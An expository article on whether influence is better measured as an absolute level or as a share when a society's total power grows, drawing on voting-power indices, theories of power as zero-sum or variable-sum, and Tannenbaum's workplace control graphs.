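# Measuring Influence as a Share or as an Amount When Society's Total Power Grows

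## Levels, shares and totals of influence

Influence, in political science and game theory, is a party's ability to affect outcomes, such as whether a bill passes or which of several plans a group carries out. The party may be a voter, a company, a state or a whole class of people. Its level of influence, also called absolute influence, is how much it can do or decide, regardless of what others have. The total is the sum of all parties' levels. A party's share, or relative influence, is its level divided by that total. For example, a party with a level of 20 in a group whose total is 100 has a share of 20%. Level and share rise and fall together while the total stays fixed. If the total grows, a party's level can rise while its share falls, so the two measures may support opposite conclusions about whether that party has gained.

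Wealth illustrates the difference between an amount and a share. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* gives quarterly estimates of US household wealth both as the amount each group holds and as its percentage of the total. CBS News reported from Federal Reserve data that the richest 1% of households held about $55 trillion, or 31.7% of the total, in the third quarter of 2025. Together, these figures imply a total of roughly $174 trillion, which cannot be worked out from the percentage alone. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, the voting theorist Machover uses wealth to explain voting power, noting that two populations of the same size can have the same distribution of relative wealth even if one is much richer. He treats the absolute quantity as primary and the relative one as derived from it.

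Shares are still popular because they make unlike cases comparable. Greenacre (2021), in *Compositional data analysis*, starts from what nine European countries spent in 2019 on defence, the economy, health and education. The raw amounts are in different currencies and come from countries of very different sizes, but percentages of each country's four-item total can be compared directly. Statisticians call this conversion normalization, or closure. It is routine in research on voting. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, defines both an absolute and a normalized version of the Banzhaf measure of voting power, then uses the normalized one. According to Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, every index of voting power except the absolute Banzhaf measure expresses only relative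 power.

### Why one share can rise only if another falls

Because all shares add up to one, changes in the shares add up to zero. When one party's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks by the same amount. This follows from dividing by the total, and it holds regardless of how the parties affect one another.

In a hypothetical society of 100 people, ten hold 20 units of influence and the other ninety hold 80. If the ten raise their holding to 80 units without affecting the ninety, the total grows from 100 units to 160. The ninety can still do everything they could do before, but their share falls from 80% to 50%.

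*Statistical computation methods for microbiome compositional data network inference* (2021) explains that when the count of one kind of microbe in a sample rises, the relative abundance of every other kind falls, even if the others are as numerous as before. Correlations between the proportions can then be negative even when the true abundances are independent. Greenacre makes the same point about the budget percentages: the constant sum creates many negative correlations, and the correlation between health and education would change if someone added more budget items to the table. With only two parties, any rise in one share means an equal fall in the other, because the shares sum to one. So if A's share of influence falls whenever B's rises, that alone does not show that A and B are in conflict.

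The usual statistical remedy is to work with ratios between the parts. The ratio of health to education spending stays the same however many other items are added to the table, which solves the problem with the budgets. But ratios can't be used to recover levels, because multiplying every part by the same constant changes the total and leaves all the ratios the same. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) discusses this property as scale invariance. If we measure influence only by ratios, we can't distinguish a society before and after everyone's influence triples.

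### Four changes to one distribution

The same groups of ten and ninety people can illustrate four changes in influence. In the first, both groups triple their influence. In the second, both gain, but the ten gain far more. In the third, 30 units move from the ninety to the ten and the total stays the same. In the fourth, the total grows, but the ninety still lose influence.

| | Level of the ten | Level of the ninety | Total | Share of the ten | Share of the ninety |
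|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Both triple | 60 | 240 | 300 | 20% | 80% |
| Unequal growth | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Transfer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Growth with a loss | 70 | 70 | 140 | 50% | 50% |

The ninety end with 50% of total influence under unequal growth, the transfer and growth with a loss, but their level goes from 80 to 150, 50 and 70 respectively. Relative comparisons between individuals do not distinguish these cases either. In all three, an average member of the ten begins with 2.25 times the influence of an average member of the ninety and ends with nine times as much.

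A party's new share equals its old share multiplied by the growth factor of its own level and divided by the growth factor of the total. Under unequal growth, the ninety's level is multiplied by 1.875 while the total triples. Under the transfer, their level is multiplied by 0.625 and the total stays the same. Under growth with a loss, the two factors are 0.875 and 1.4. The quotient is 0.625 in all three cases, so the ninety's share falls from 80% to 50% each time. A party loses share whenever its level grows more slowly than the total. Under unequal growth the total reached 300 units, so the ninety needed 240 to keep their 80%. They got 150, which is 70 more than they started with and 90 fewer than they needed.

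Both the tripling and the unequal growth count as shared growth, defined as a change in which every party's level rises. Whether the unequal growth leaves the ninety better off depends on what the influence is for. If they want to build, learn or travel, and the ten do not get in their way, 150 units are better than 80. If the two groups are fighting over a single decision that the stronger side wins, the ninety have gone from a four-to-one advantage to an even match, and the extra units may not help them. One group's level is therefore not enough on its own, because someone who knew only that the ninety had risen from 80 to 150 would miss that the ten had risen from 20 to 150.

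Published figures often don't show which row applies. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that labor's share of US income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947. Labor's share could fall even in a year of large raises if profits grew faster. The economist Gregory Daco put the rise in pay at 2.6%, which was no change or a slight fall after inflation. On that estimate, workers were close to the line between merely falling behind and losing outright.

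### The missing unit

The example assumes a unit of influence, but a real one is hard to find, and influence in general may not have one. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) argues this by comparing power with money. The owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory because both have a price. A state that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to convert that ability into leadership of the Third World. Some resources even become liabilities in a different setting. Baldwin notes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would surely lose. He concludes that a statement about power means little unless it specifies who is trying to get whom to do what, and that better methods will not produce a common denominator because none exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* likewise describes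 the measurement of power as "fraught with methodological difficulty."

Measuring influence as a share still requires a common unit, because a share is one level divided by the total, and levels can only be added up if they have the same unit. A figure such as "50% of the influence" looks more secure than "150 units of influence" only because the unit cancels out in the division.

### Voting games, winning coalitions and swings

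Measuring influence in voting doesn't require an assumed unit, because one can count the situations in which a vote matters. The standard model, the simple voting game, has a set of players (the voters) and a rule that classifies every possible group of them as winning or losing. A winning coalition is a group whose members can pass a proposal by all voting yes. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the usual conditions: the empty group loses, the group of all players wins, and adding a supporter to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Members of a coalition need not have agreed to act together, and may simply be on the same side.

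Many such games are weighted, meaning that each player has a weight, such as a number of votes or shares, and a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a threshold called the quota. Napel's opening example is a council of three members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Passing a proposal takes any two members, so the member with 15% is as useful an ally as the member with 48%.

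Influence can be measured exactly by counting swings. A swing is a split of the other voters into yes and no in which one voter's choice decides the outcome. The member with 15% faces four possible combinations of votes from the other two. If both vote yes, the proposal passes regardless, and if both vote no, it fails regardless. In the remaining two cases, the 15% member decides the outcome. Each of the other members also has two swings out of four, so all three have equal influence despite their unequal weights.

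Counting swings can separate level from share without an invented unit. Machover compares two committees of seven, one requiring unanimity and the other a simple majority. Members of each committee are interchangeable, so each has a one-seventh share. Under unanimity, a member has a swing only if all six others vote yes, which happens in one of 64 divisions. Under majority rule, a member has a swing whenever the others split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 divisions. Switching from unanimity to majority rule therefore multiplies each member's swings by 20 while shares stay the same, as they do in the row where both groups triple.

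Level and share can also move in opposite directions. Turnovec and colleagues describe a committee of five with weights 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9. The members have 9, 7, 1, 1 and 1 swings, out of a possible 16 each. If the largest member permanently stops using one of its six votes and the quota stays at 9, the counts become 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The largest member has lost a swing, but its share has risen from 9/19 (about 47%) to 8/16 (50%) because the total has fallen. Similarly, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) report in *A Priori Voting Power* that when Spain and Portugal joined the European Union's Council of Ministers in 1986, all ten existing members lost voting power, but Ireland's share rose because it lost much less than most.

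Even this unit does not add up as money does. Under the Council's rules of 1958, France and Germany each had a swing with probability 0.3125 and Belgium with probability 0.1875, if all other members voted at random. These figures sum to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three countries had bound themselves to vote as one bloc, the bloc would have had a swing with probability 0.75. Turnovec and colleagues work out that the sum of the members' levels is the average number of members who have a swing in a random division, which differs from what the members could do together. The 20 and 80 units of the ten and the ninety are also sums over individuals, so the table assumes that the units add when it treats either group as a single party.

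### Two questions about growth

Growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI) makes the distinction pressing because it could raise the total quickly while changing who holds it. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects the AI boom to speed up the decline in labor's share of US income, slowing wage growth and possibly reducing real wages. These two outcomes correspond roughly to the ninety ending at 150 and at 70. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people keep considerable wealth in absolute terms but gradually lose relative economic influence.

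One question is whether any measure can separate the four changes using observable quantities. The other is which of the changes should be called concentration. Presumably everyone would call the transfer concentration and nobody would call the tripling that. Unequal growth is disputed, and common definitions do not settle it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes the risk as AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups, leading to an inequitable distribution of benefits and greater inequality. That description fits equally well whether the ninety have nearly doubled their influence or lost three-eighths of it.

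## Whether power is a fixed sum

The ten and the ninety can both gain influence only if the total can grow. Many political thinkers have denied that it can, arguing that whatever power one party gains, others must lose. Game theorists call such a situation zero-sum, and call it variable-sum if everyone can gain, or everyone can lose, at the same time. If power is zero-sum, it makes little difference whether we measure levels or shares.

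In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, Read (2012) finds the zero-sum view in sources as far apart as Thucydides and ancient Javanese culture. Benedict Anderson, whom he cites on Java, suspected that even Europeans had no alternative to it until the Industrial Revolution. The mercantilists of early modern Europe thought wealth was also zero-sum, and concluded that a nation enriched itself by impoverishing its trading partners. The zero-sum view of power has lasted better than that of wealth. Robert Gilpin, a realist scholar of international relations, accepted in 1975 that two states can both grow richer but held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss.

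### The argument from conflict

The usual argument for a fixed sum is that power appears in conflict, when one party gets its way against another. One side succeeds only if the other fails, so any power that one side gains is power that the other loses.

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the fixed-sum view in *Elements of Law*. He argued that people's powers hinder one another, so power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers cancel out. If A has 50 soldiers and B has 30, A is ahead by 20. If each recruits 30 more, A is still ahead by 20, so on Hobbes's account neither has gained power.

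Yet in *Leviathan* Hobbes gives a general definition of a person's power as their present means of obtaining some apparent future good, and he includes eloquence and riches as well as force. As Read points out, this definition does not require that the good come at someone else's expense. Conflict comes from the circumstances Hobbes goes on to describe, in which people compete for scarce goods without enforceable laws and the safest plan is to attack first. That account does not settle whether power works the same way under a functioning legal system.

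The argument also has a gap, because the total number of wins is fixed only if the number of disputes is fixed. Suppose a council settles 10 disputed questions a year, and A's side wins 6 while B's side wins 4. If the council starts settling 20 a year and the proportions stay the same, A's side wins 12 and B's side wins 8. Every dispute still has one winner and one loser, but both sides get their way twice as often. B's side also loses 12 times instead of 6, so whether it has become more powerful depends on whether we count its wins or its wins minus its losses.

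The conclusion also requires that power exist only in conflict, which is a much stronger claim than that power can be observed there. William Riker, in his theory of political coalitions, proposed treating democratic politics as a purely zero-sum game. He acknowledged that the participants have common advantages but set these aside to concentrate on how to win. That simplification may be useful for studying coalitions, but it can't settle whether power can grow, because Riker left out the cases in which it would.

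Some conflicts fit the view that power is a fixed sum. Clausewitz thought that in war the two sides' interests are exact opposites, even if both would like to avoid ruin. Hobbes's "glory" is the pleasure of being more powerful than a rival, so one person's glory requires another's defeat unless, as Read notes, both privately feel superior and nothing forces them to find out who is right.

### How conflict entered Dahl's definition

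In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the degree to which A can make B act differently from how B would have acted without A. This definition does not require B to lose. A good teacher gets pupils to do things they would not have done on their own, and the pupils benefit.

Read argues that this definition became zero-sum only when researchers applied it. To do so, they had to know what B would have done without A. In the 1960s and 1970s debates about who held power in American communities, nearly everyone assumed that B would have done whatever B preferred, or whatever was in B's interest. Researchers therefore looked for cases in which B acted against those preferences or interests because of A. Nelson Polsby wrote that direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of who could affect outcomes. Dahl would infer a ruling elite only if its preferences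 conflicted with those of other groups and regularly prevailed.

There is a good reason to look for power where people disagree. If a mayor and the voters both want a bridge and the city builds one, we can't tell which of them could have had it built against the other's wishes. We could find out if they disagreed. But the mayor and the voters may still have power while they agree.

Dahl's critics tied power to conflict even more closely. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people also keep issues that threaten them off the public agenda, and Steven Lukes added in 1974 that they can shape what others want. Lukes defined exercising power over someone as affecting that person contrary to his or her interests, which made harm part of the definition. In 2005 he replaced this with a definition that allows for good effects as well as bad ones, and used "domination" for power at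 others' expense. Read suggests that Lukes changed his definition to avoid the conclusion that the oppressed can free themselves only by becoming the new dominators, which follows if power always harms the people subject to it.

### Parsons and the production of power

The most elaborate challenge to the zero-sum view came out of a dispute about the concentration of power. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was acquiring more and more of the real power in American society. A year later, the sociologist Talcott Parsons disputed both Mills's evidence and his idea of power. He wrote that Mills saw power only as a way for those who have it to get what they want at the expense of the "outs".

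That may be unfair to Mills. Scott (2017) writes in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis* that Mills considered it plausible that a ruling class dominates capitalist societies but treated this as a hypothesis to test. Read observes that Mills could also have been right about America even if Parsons was right about power. Total power may be able to grow in general while a small group in a particular country gains at everyone else's expense.

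Parsons compared power to wealth, which people must produce before they can divide it. He argued that power is a society's capacity to mobilize its resources for goals the public has committed itself to. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* sets out his distinction. Distributive power is the power of A over B, and if there is a fixed amount of it, one can gain only when the other loses. Collective power is the power A and B have together, which they can increase by cooperating.

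The entry describes collective power as joint power over a third party, so a gain in collective power may not increase the total. If A and B cooperate to conquer C, their gain is C's loss, whereas they could irrigate a desert together without anyone losing. Machiavelli, as Read interprets him, thought that the Senate and people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering someone else, and that they would turn on each other as soon as they had no external enemy.

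In 1963 Parsons extended the comparison to banking. Depositors entrust their savings to a bank, which lends the money to firms, and the firms' investments can make the whole economy richer. Similarly, citizens entrust a government with power by committing themselves to obey its laws and support its policies, and its leaders can then pursue shared goals that were previously out of reach. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's economic role in the 1930s. The process can also reverse. Credit collapses when depositors panic and all demand their money at once, and Parsons thought McCarthyism had set off a similar collapse of trust in government. He kept the fixed sum as a special case, in which leaders and citizens merely carry on with their routines and one party's gain in power is another's loss, much as in an economy without new investment.

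### Problems with the comparison to money

In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin criticized Parsons's comparison of power to money. He argued that money is a means of getting people to sell things, whereas most theorists regard power as a relation in which A gets B to act. He concluded that the economic counterpart of political power is purchasing power, which a buyer can have some of without money, for example by offering goods in exchange or by having an honest face. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, likewise objected that power is a hierarchical relation between people, not an instrument they use in their dealings, as money is.

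Money also provides the common unit that power lacks. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 kinds of resource and no money, in which each resource would need 499,999 prices. People avoid this by agreeing to price everything in one resource. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as dollars, but nobody has agreed how many votes a soldier is worth. This is a serious difficulty for Parsons because his claim is about the total amount of power. An economist can check whether a country's purchasing power has grown by comparing the growth of its money supply with the rise in prices, but no comparable calculation exists for the power created by the New Deal.

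The banking comparison works only if its account of banking is accurate. Baldwin finds that two writers who developed it, James Coleman and Karl Deutsch, wrongly assumed that banks lend more than people deposit. If banks must keep 20% of deposits in reserve, a deposit of $10 million can lead to $40 million in new loans, but only if the borrowed money keeps returning to the banks, whose deposits then reach $50 million. A government likewise can't build on support it doesn't have, and the process stops when those who receive support no longer trust the system enough to put it back. Baldwin also warns against confusing power with its symbols. If everyone wore a police uniform, there would be more symbols of authority, but real police officers would have less power.

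Even if total power grows, Parsons has little to say about who gets the increase. Read compares him to an economist who can track GDP but has nothing useful to say about median household income. Parsons's theory also offers no way to distinguish goals that people really share from those of a privileged group that claims to speak for everyone. The sociologist Michael Mann drew on the theory to reconstruct how the first states arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. Cooperation gave these states enormous new power, but Mann speculates that most of their inhabitants lost by it, because they could no longer leave. This resembles the example of the ten and the ninety, in which growth came with a loss. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, judged that Parsons had been at least as one-sided as the theorists he opposed, since he brushed aside most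 of the points in dispute.

### Arendt's alternative

The philosopher Hannah Arendt also located power in groups. In her view, it arises when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. Read thinks her account has an advantage over Parsons's because it gives individuals a role. Citizens may have conflicting aims, and each can show their distinctiveness by acting in public, as long as they maintain the common political life that makes such action possible.

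But Arendt treats power as something a group either has or doesn't, so her account is of little help in deciding whether a society has more power than before, or which of its members have most. She also calls power and violence opposites, which leads her into contradictions. She credits the Vietnamese guerrillas' success against American forces to their power rather than to violence, of which the Americans had superior means, although the guerrillas also used violence very effectively. Read thinks she makes the zero-sum theorists' mistake in reverse by reserving the word "power" for cooperation, while they reserve it for conflict.

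Read wants a theory that covers both, and he considers what it should count as a collective gain. A large increase in total power that went to very few people would not qualify. Requiring that everyone gain would be too strict, because even the mildest reform takes some power from somebody, so the requirement would protect every existing regime. Shared growth, which requires that everyone gain, clearly describes one kind of change but would be a poor test of whether a change is desirable.

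### Power to and power over

Much of the disagreement comes from using "power" in two senses. Power to do something is an ability, such as being able to read or build a bridge. Power over someone is the ability to affect what that person does.

Power to do things generally has no fixed sum, since someone who learns to read takes nothing from those who already can. The philosopher Peter Morriss, who regarded power as essentially an ability, concluded that power itself never has a fixed sum, though occasionally one person can gain it only when another loses it. Read thinks this dismisses the problem too easily, because one person's power over others affects their power to do things. A landowner who fences off the only well in a valley gains power over the neighbours, who lose the power to water their animals.

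Power over people need not have a fixed sum either. Baldwin illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe and Friday. While they live on separate islands, neither has any power over the other. When Friday moves to Crusoe's island, both may gain some. If Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each can affect the other's movements more than before. Baldwin concludes that Parsons solved a problem that did not exist, because Dahl and the other theorists Parsons criticized had never assumed a fixed sum. This is compatible with Read's account, in which their research methods introduced the assumption.

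The handcuffs work as an example because Dahl's concept of political power leaves out control over one's own behaviour. Suppose each man at first decides all of his own movements, and once handcuffed decides half of his own and half of the other's. Each man's power over the other has risen from zero to a half. But if we also count each man's control over himself, his total is one man's movements both before and after. The sum for the pair must be two both times, because we are dividing up control of two men.

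A fixed sum is therefore most plausible for power over others when people want incompatible things and the number of decisions at stake is fixed. An election for a single office fits this description, but only in isolation. Mark Haugaard argues that democratic rules increase the total amount of power because they leave the losers able to compete again, whereas the loser of a violent struggle may stay subordinate permanently. Read adds that this depends on the losers having a real chance of winning next time. If the same side always loses, the rules probably don't give it much power.

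### Tannenbaum's control graph

Workplaces offer a way to test whether total power can vary. Tannenbaum (1962) observed in *Control in Organizations* that many administrators think of control as a fixed quantity, so that giving workers more means giving managers less. He defined control as any process by which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do. In 98% of the organizations in one set of surveys, the average worker thought workers had too little control. None of the supervisory groups who answered the same questions thought workers should have more.

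To draw Tannenbaum's control graph, researchers ask members of an organization to rate how much say or influence each level of the hierarchy has, usually on a scale from one to five. They average the ratings for each level and plot them from the highest rank on the left to the lowest on the right. The curve's average height represents the total amount of control, and its slope represents how that control is distributed. If managers, supervisors and workers score 4, 3 and 2, for example, the height is 3 and the curve falls by one point per level. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 would raise the height to 4 without changing the slope, while scores of 3, 3 and 3 would flatten the curve and keep the height at 3.

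F. C. Mann and L. R. Hoffman asked workers at an older power plant and at a new, highly automated one to rate influence in this way. The top three rows show the average ratings, and the other rows are calculated from those averages.

| | Old plant | New plant |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| Average height | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| Front office minus men | 1.92 | 1.36 |
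| Front office's share of the sum | 47% | 40% |

The new plant's curve was higher and flatter. The men and the foremen had clearly more influence than those in the old plant, while the front office had almost exactly as much. The front office's share was seven percentage points smaller because the others had more, so the shares alone would suggest that it had lost influence to them. The men did not seem troubled by the foremen's greater influence, as 66% were very satisfied with their immediate supervisor, compared with 36% in the old plant.

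Other studies linked high total control to good performance. Rensis Likert analysed 31 departments that did similar work in a large service company, and compared the most productive third with the least productive. Employees in the productive departments attributed more influence to the department manager, the supervisors and the men. In an unpublished comparison of 40 insurance agencies, all three levels of agent had more influence in the 20 with high sales than in the 20 with low sales. Tannenbaum (1961), in *Control and Effectiveness in a Voluntary Organization*, studied over a hundred local branches of the League of Women Voters. He predicted that branches would be more effective if their control curves were higher and rose towards the ordinary members, and the data at least partly supported this. Members had more control in the effective branches, and leaders had no less. In 30 car dealerships,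 however, researchers found no relation between total control and effectiveness. Tannenbaum suggested that salespeople who compete with one another may have less need of mutual influence.

A study of four labour unions fits the pattern. Members and leaders both had more influence in the two more effective unions, so influence inside a union was not a fixed sum. But the boundary of the group matters, because members of the strong union may have gained some of their influence from the company, which the graph leaves out. The personnel manager at the most powerful union's plant remarked that the union kept management on its toes, while a field representative of the least effective union said that the company could make life hard for the workers if it wanted to.

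### Ratings, reliability and cause

The control graph records what members believe about influence, and they could be wrong. Zupanov and Tannenbaum acknowledged this in the title of their study of Yugoslav industrial firms, which describes the distribution of control "as perceived by members". People who like their workplace may give everyone in it a high score. There are some safeguards against this. Likert took productivity from company records, and judges in the League's national office rated the local branches' performance, so the people who rated influence did not also rate performance. At the power plants, supervisors largely agreed with the men about how much influence each group had. But none of these checks rules out the possibility that employees credit everyone with influence because they know their department is doing well.

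The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Averaging many answers reduces random errors but not errors that everyone makes. The questions also differed by level. The power plant workers rated how much say the foreman gave them, but for the foremen and the front office they rated how much say each had in the plant as a whole. The front office already scored 4.56 out of 5 in the old plant, which left little room to record a gain. And the scale has no natural zero. If "hardly any say" counted as zero instead of one, the front office's share would fall from 54% in the old plant to 43% in the new one, and the sum would grow by 23% instead of 15%. The new plant's curve would still be higher, but the percentages depend on where the scale starts.

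It's also hard to tell from comparisons between organizations whether influence improves performance or success gives people more influence. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which a large company let about 200 clerks make decisions about work assignments, vacation schedules, overtime and other matters that their superiors had previously decided. The clerks reported having more control, with no corresponding loss for supervisors and managers, and their morale and productivity rose. But productivity also rose in a contrasting group whose control the company reduced, although morale and loyalty fell there and Tannenbaum doubted that the arrangement could last. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more total control raises output. It is better evidence that power isn't a fixed sum, because showing that requires only that one level can gain control without another losing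 it.

In the effective unions and the departments with high total control, members had more influence, but they also behaved more alike and were under more pressure to conform. Tannenbaum's explanation is that influence in such groups tends to be mutual, so a member who controls more is not controlled less. The total on the graph, like Crusoe's and Friday's power over each other, leaves out the control over themselves that people give up.

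## The absolute Banzhaf measure and what normalizing removes

Tannenbaum's control graph depends on what employees believe about influence, and its scale has no natural zero. Counting a voter's swings avoids both problems, because the count depends only on the voting rule, and a voter whose vote never changes the outcome has zero swings.

### Swings as a probability

For any voter in a body of n voters, the others can split into yes and no in 2^(n−1) ways. The voter's absolute Banzhaf measure is the number of those splits in which the voter has a swing, meaning that their vote decides the outcome, divided by 2^(n−1). If all the others vote by tossing fair coins, every split is equally likely, and the measure is the probability that the voter has a swing. It is one for a dictator and zero for a dummy, a voter who never has a swing.

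The normalized Banzhaf index is a voter's absolute measure divided by the sum of all voters' absolute measures. Napel warns that this division destroys the measure's probabilistic meaning. A voter with an absolute measure of 1/4 decides one vote in four on average, whereas an index of 1/4 isn't the probability of any event in the voting.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, arrived at the absolute measure in 1946 from a different starting point, by asking how often a voter ends up on the winning side. A voter who has a swing is always on the winning side. When a voter has no swing, the others have already settled the outcome, and a vote cast by coin toss matches it half the time. If ψ is the absolute measure, the probability of being on the winning side is therefore ψ + (1 − ψ)/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2, which is called Penrose's identity.

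The six-member Council of Ministers of 1958 illustrates the identity. Felsenthal and Machover count 64 possible divisions of the Council, and France was on the winning side in 42 of them, or 65.6%, which equals one half plus half of France's measure of 0.3125. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 divisions, exactly half, and all of this success was luck because it never had a swing. Its single vote could never change the outcome, since every other member had an even number of votes and the quota was 12.

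### When everyone's level rises and most shares fall

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, give an example in which the measure and the index move in opposite directions. Three voters have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The first voter has a swing only if the second and third both say yes. The fourth can say yes or no, so this happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations of the other three voters' choices. If the fourth voter receives a vote and the quota stays at three, the first voter has a swing whenever exactly two of the other three say yes, which happens in 3 of the 8.

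| | Fourth voter has no vote | Fourth voter has one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of each of the first three | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Measure of the fourth | 0 | 3/8 |
| Total | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Index of each of the first three | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Index of the fourth | 0 | 1/4 |

This is shared growth, because all four levels rise. By Penrose's identity, the first three voters' chance of being on the winning side rises from 62.5% to 68.75%. Someone who had only the index would wrongly conclude that these three had lost power to the fourth.

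However, each of the three voters could block any proposal alone under the first rule, and none of them can under the second. The absolute measure can hide this loss because it counts the swings in which a voter carries a proposal together with those in which a voter blocks one, so a voter's score can rise even when they lose a veto. James Coleman's measures treat the two abilities separately.

In Machover's two committees of seven, where all members have equal shares, the measures add up to about 0.11 under unanimity and 2.19 under simple majority. Members are on the winning side 50.8% of the time under unanimity, little more often than a dummy, and 65.6% of the time under simple majority. Machover adds that not everyone would prefer majority rule. A member who expects to agree with the others as often as not would choose it, but one who expects to be against them, as Margaret Thatcher often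 was in Europe, would rather have the veto. Greater influence benefits a member on average when votes are random, but a particular voter may have good reason to expect a different pattern of votes.

### How normalizing became the habit

Few people read Penrose's work on voting, and mainstream writers on the subject hardly mentioned it until the late 1990s. In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an index that treats voting power as a share of a prize, and most researchers came to think of voting power that way.

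John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, rediscovered Penrose's approach in 1965, soon after the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's. Banzhaf compared legislators by the ratio of their swings, which is enough to check whether two legislators have equal power under the same rule. Dividing both counts by the total number of swings leaves that ratio unchanged. His followers introduced the index whose values add up to one, and Felsenthal and Machover don't know which follower used it first.

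Researchers went wrong when they used the index to compare two different rules. If a voter's index was higher under the second rule, they concluded that the voter had become more powerful, even though total power had also changed. Felsenthal and Machover say they made this mistake too. In 1995 they noticed that a voter who takes over another's vote can end up with a lower index, and concluded that the index must be defective.

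One of Felsenthal and Machover's examples has seven voters with weights 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 11. The largest voter annexes one of the small ones, so its weight becomes 7. Its absolute measure rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its index falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. The index falls because the four remaining small voters also gain. Each had a swing in 1 of 64 splits and now has one in 1 of 32. The total of all voters' measures rises by more than 4%, while the largest voter's own measure rises by only 3%. By 1998 Felsenthal and Machover had concluded that the index was sound as a measure of relative influence. The annexing voter had gained power, and they had mistaken its loss of share for a loss of power.

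Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, warned that the usual normalization was "not as innocent as it seems" and preferred to work with the probabilities of a swing. Most users of the index ignored the warning. A year later the political philosopher Brian Barry attacked the index as a gimmick, partly because he thought it assumed that the power in a committee sums to one. He then proposed his own measure, decisiveness. Under random voting it equals half the absolute Banzhaf measure, so he had reinvented the quantity from which the index is calculated.

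### Why the Shapley-Shubik index has no absolute version

Omitting the last division in the Banzhaf index gives an absolute measure, but the Shapley-Shubik index has no absolute measure behind it. It is calculated from every possible order in which the voters could join in support of a proposal, one after another. In each order, exactly one voter, the pivot, brings the support up to the quota. A voter's index is the proportion of orders in which that voter is the pivot, so the values add up to one under any voting rule. In the four-voter example, the first voter's index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and there is no absolute figure to compare with that fall.

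The index is a special case of the Shapley value, an estimate of how much each player can expect to receive from a game in which groups earn something together and divide it. Shapley and Shubik treated passing a proposal as winning a prize fixed at one. As Felsenthal and Machover explain, the size of the prize depends on the particular bill, not on the voting rule. A council that moves from dividing £1 million to dividing £1 billion therefore keeps the same index values.

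Coleman objected in 1971 that a vote usually has no prize to divide. It decides whether a bill passes, and the bill's consequences fall on supporters and opponents alike. He allowed for exceptions such as a party convention, where the winning candidate can reward the delegations that backed him. For ordinary legislation, his objection counts against treating influence as a share.

The two approaches are closer mathematically than this dispute suggests. Dubey and Shapley proved that only the absolute Banzhaf measure meets four conditions. The first two are that voters' names make no difference and that dummies get zero. The third relates a voter's power under two rules to that voter's power when a proposal must pass both rules and when it must pass at least one. The fourth sets total power equal to the number of all voters' swings divided by 2^(n−1). Napel points out that setting the total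 to one instead gives the Shapley-Shubik index, and he admits that the Banzhaf version of this condition is artificial. We therefore can't use the axioms to decide whether total influence varies, because each list assumes an answer. The better argument for the absolute measure is that its values are probabilities, and the probabilities of overlapping events need not add up to one.

In practice, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices often give nearly the same shares. For a board with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the largest member's share is 45% under Shapley-Shubik and 44% under Banzhaf. The five members' absolute Banzhaf measures add up to 1.5625.

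### Greater capability and higher stakes

The absolute Banzhaf measure has a variable total, so it can distinguish shared growth in power from concentration when the growth comes from a better voting rule. Other kinds of growth mostly leave the measure unchanged.

Multiplying every voter's weight and the quota by ten doesn't change which coalitions win, so every measure of power stays the same. Napel's council with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes is the same game as one where three members have one vote each and any two can pass a proposal. Weights are only a way of writing down which coalitions win. If every shareholder in a company becomes ten times richer, their votes are just as decisive as before.

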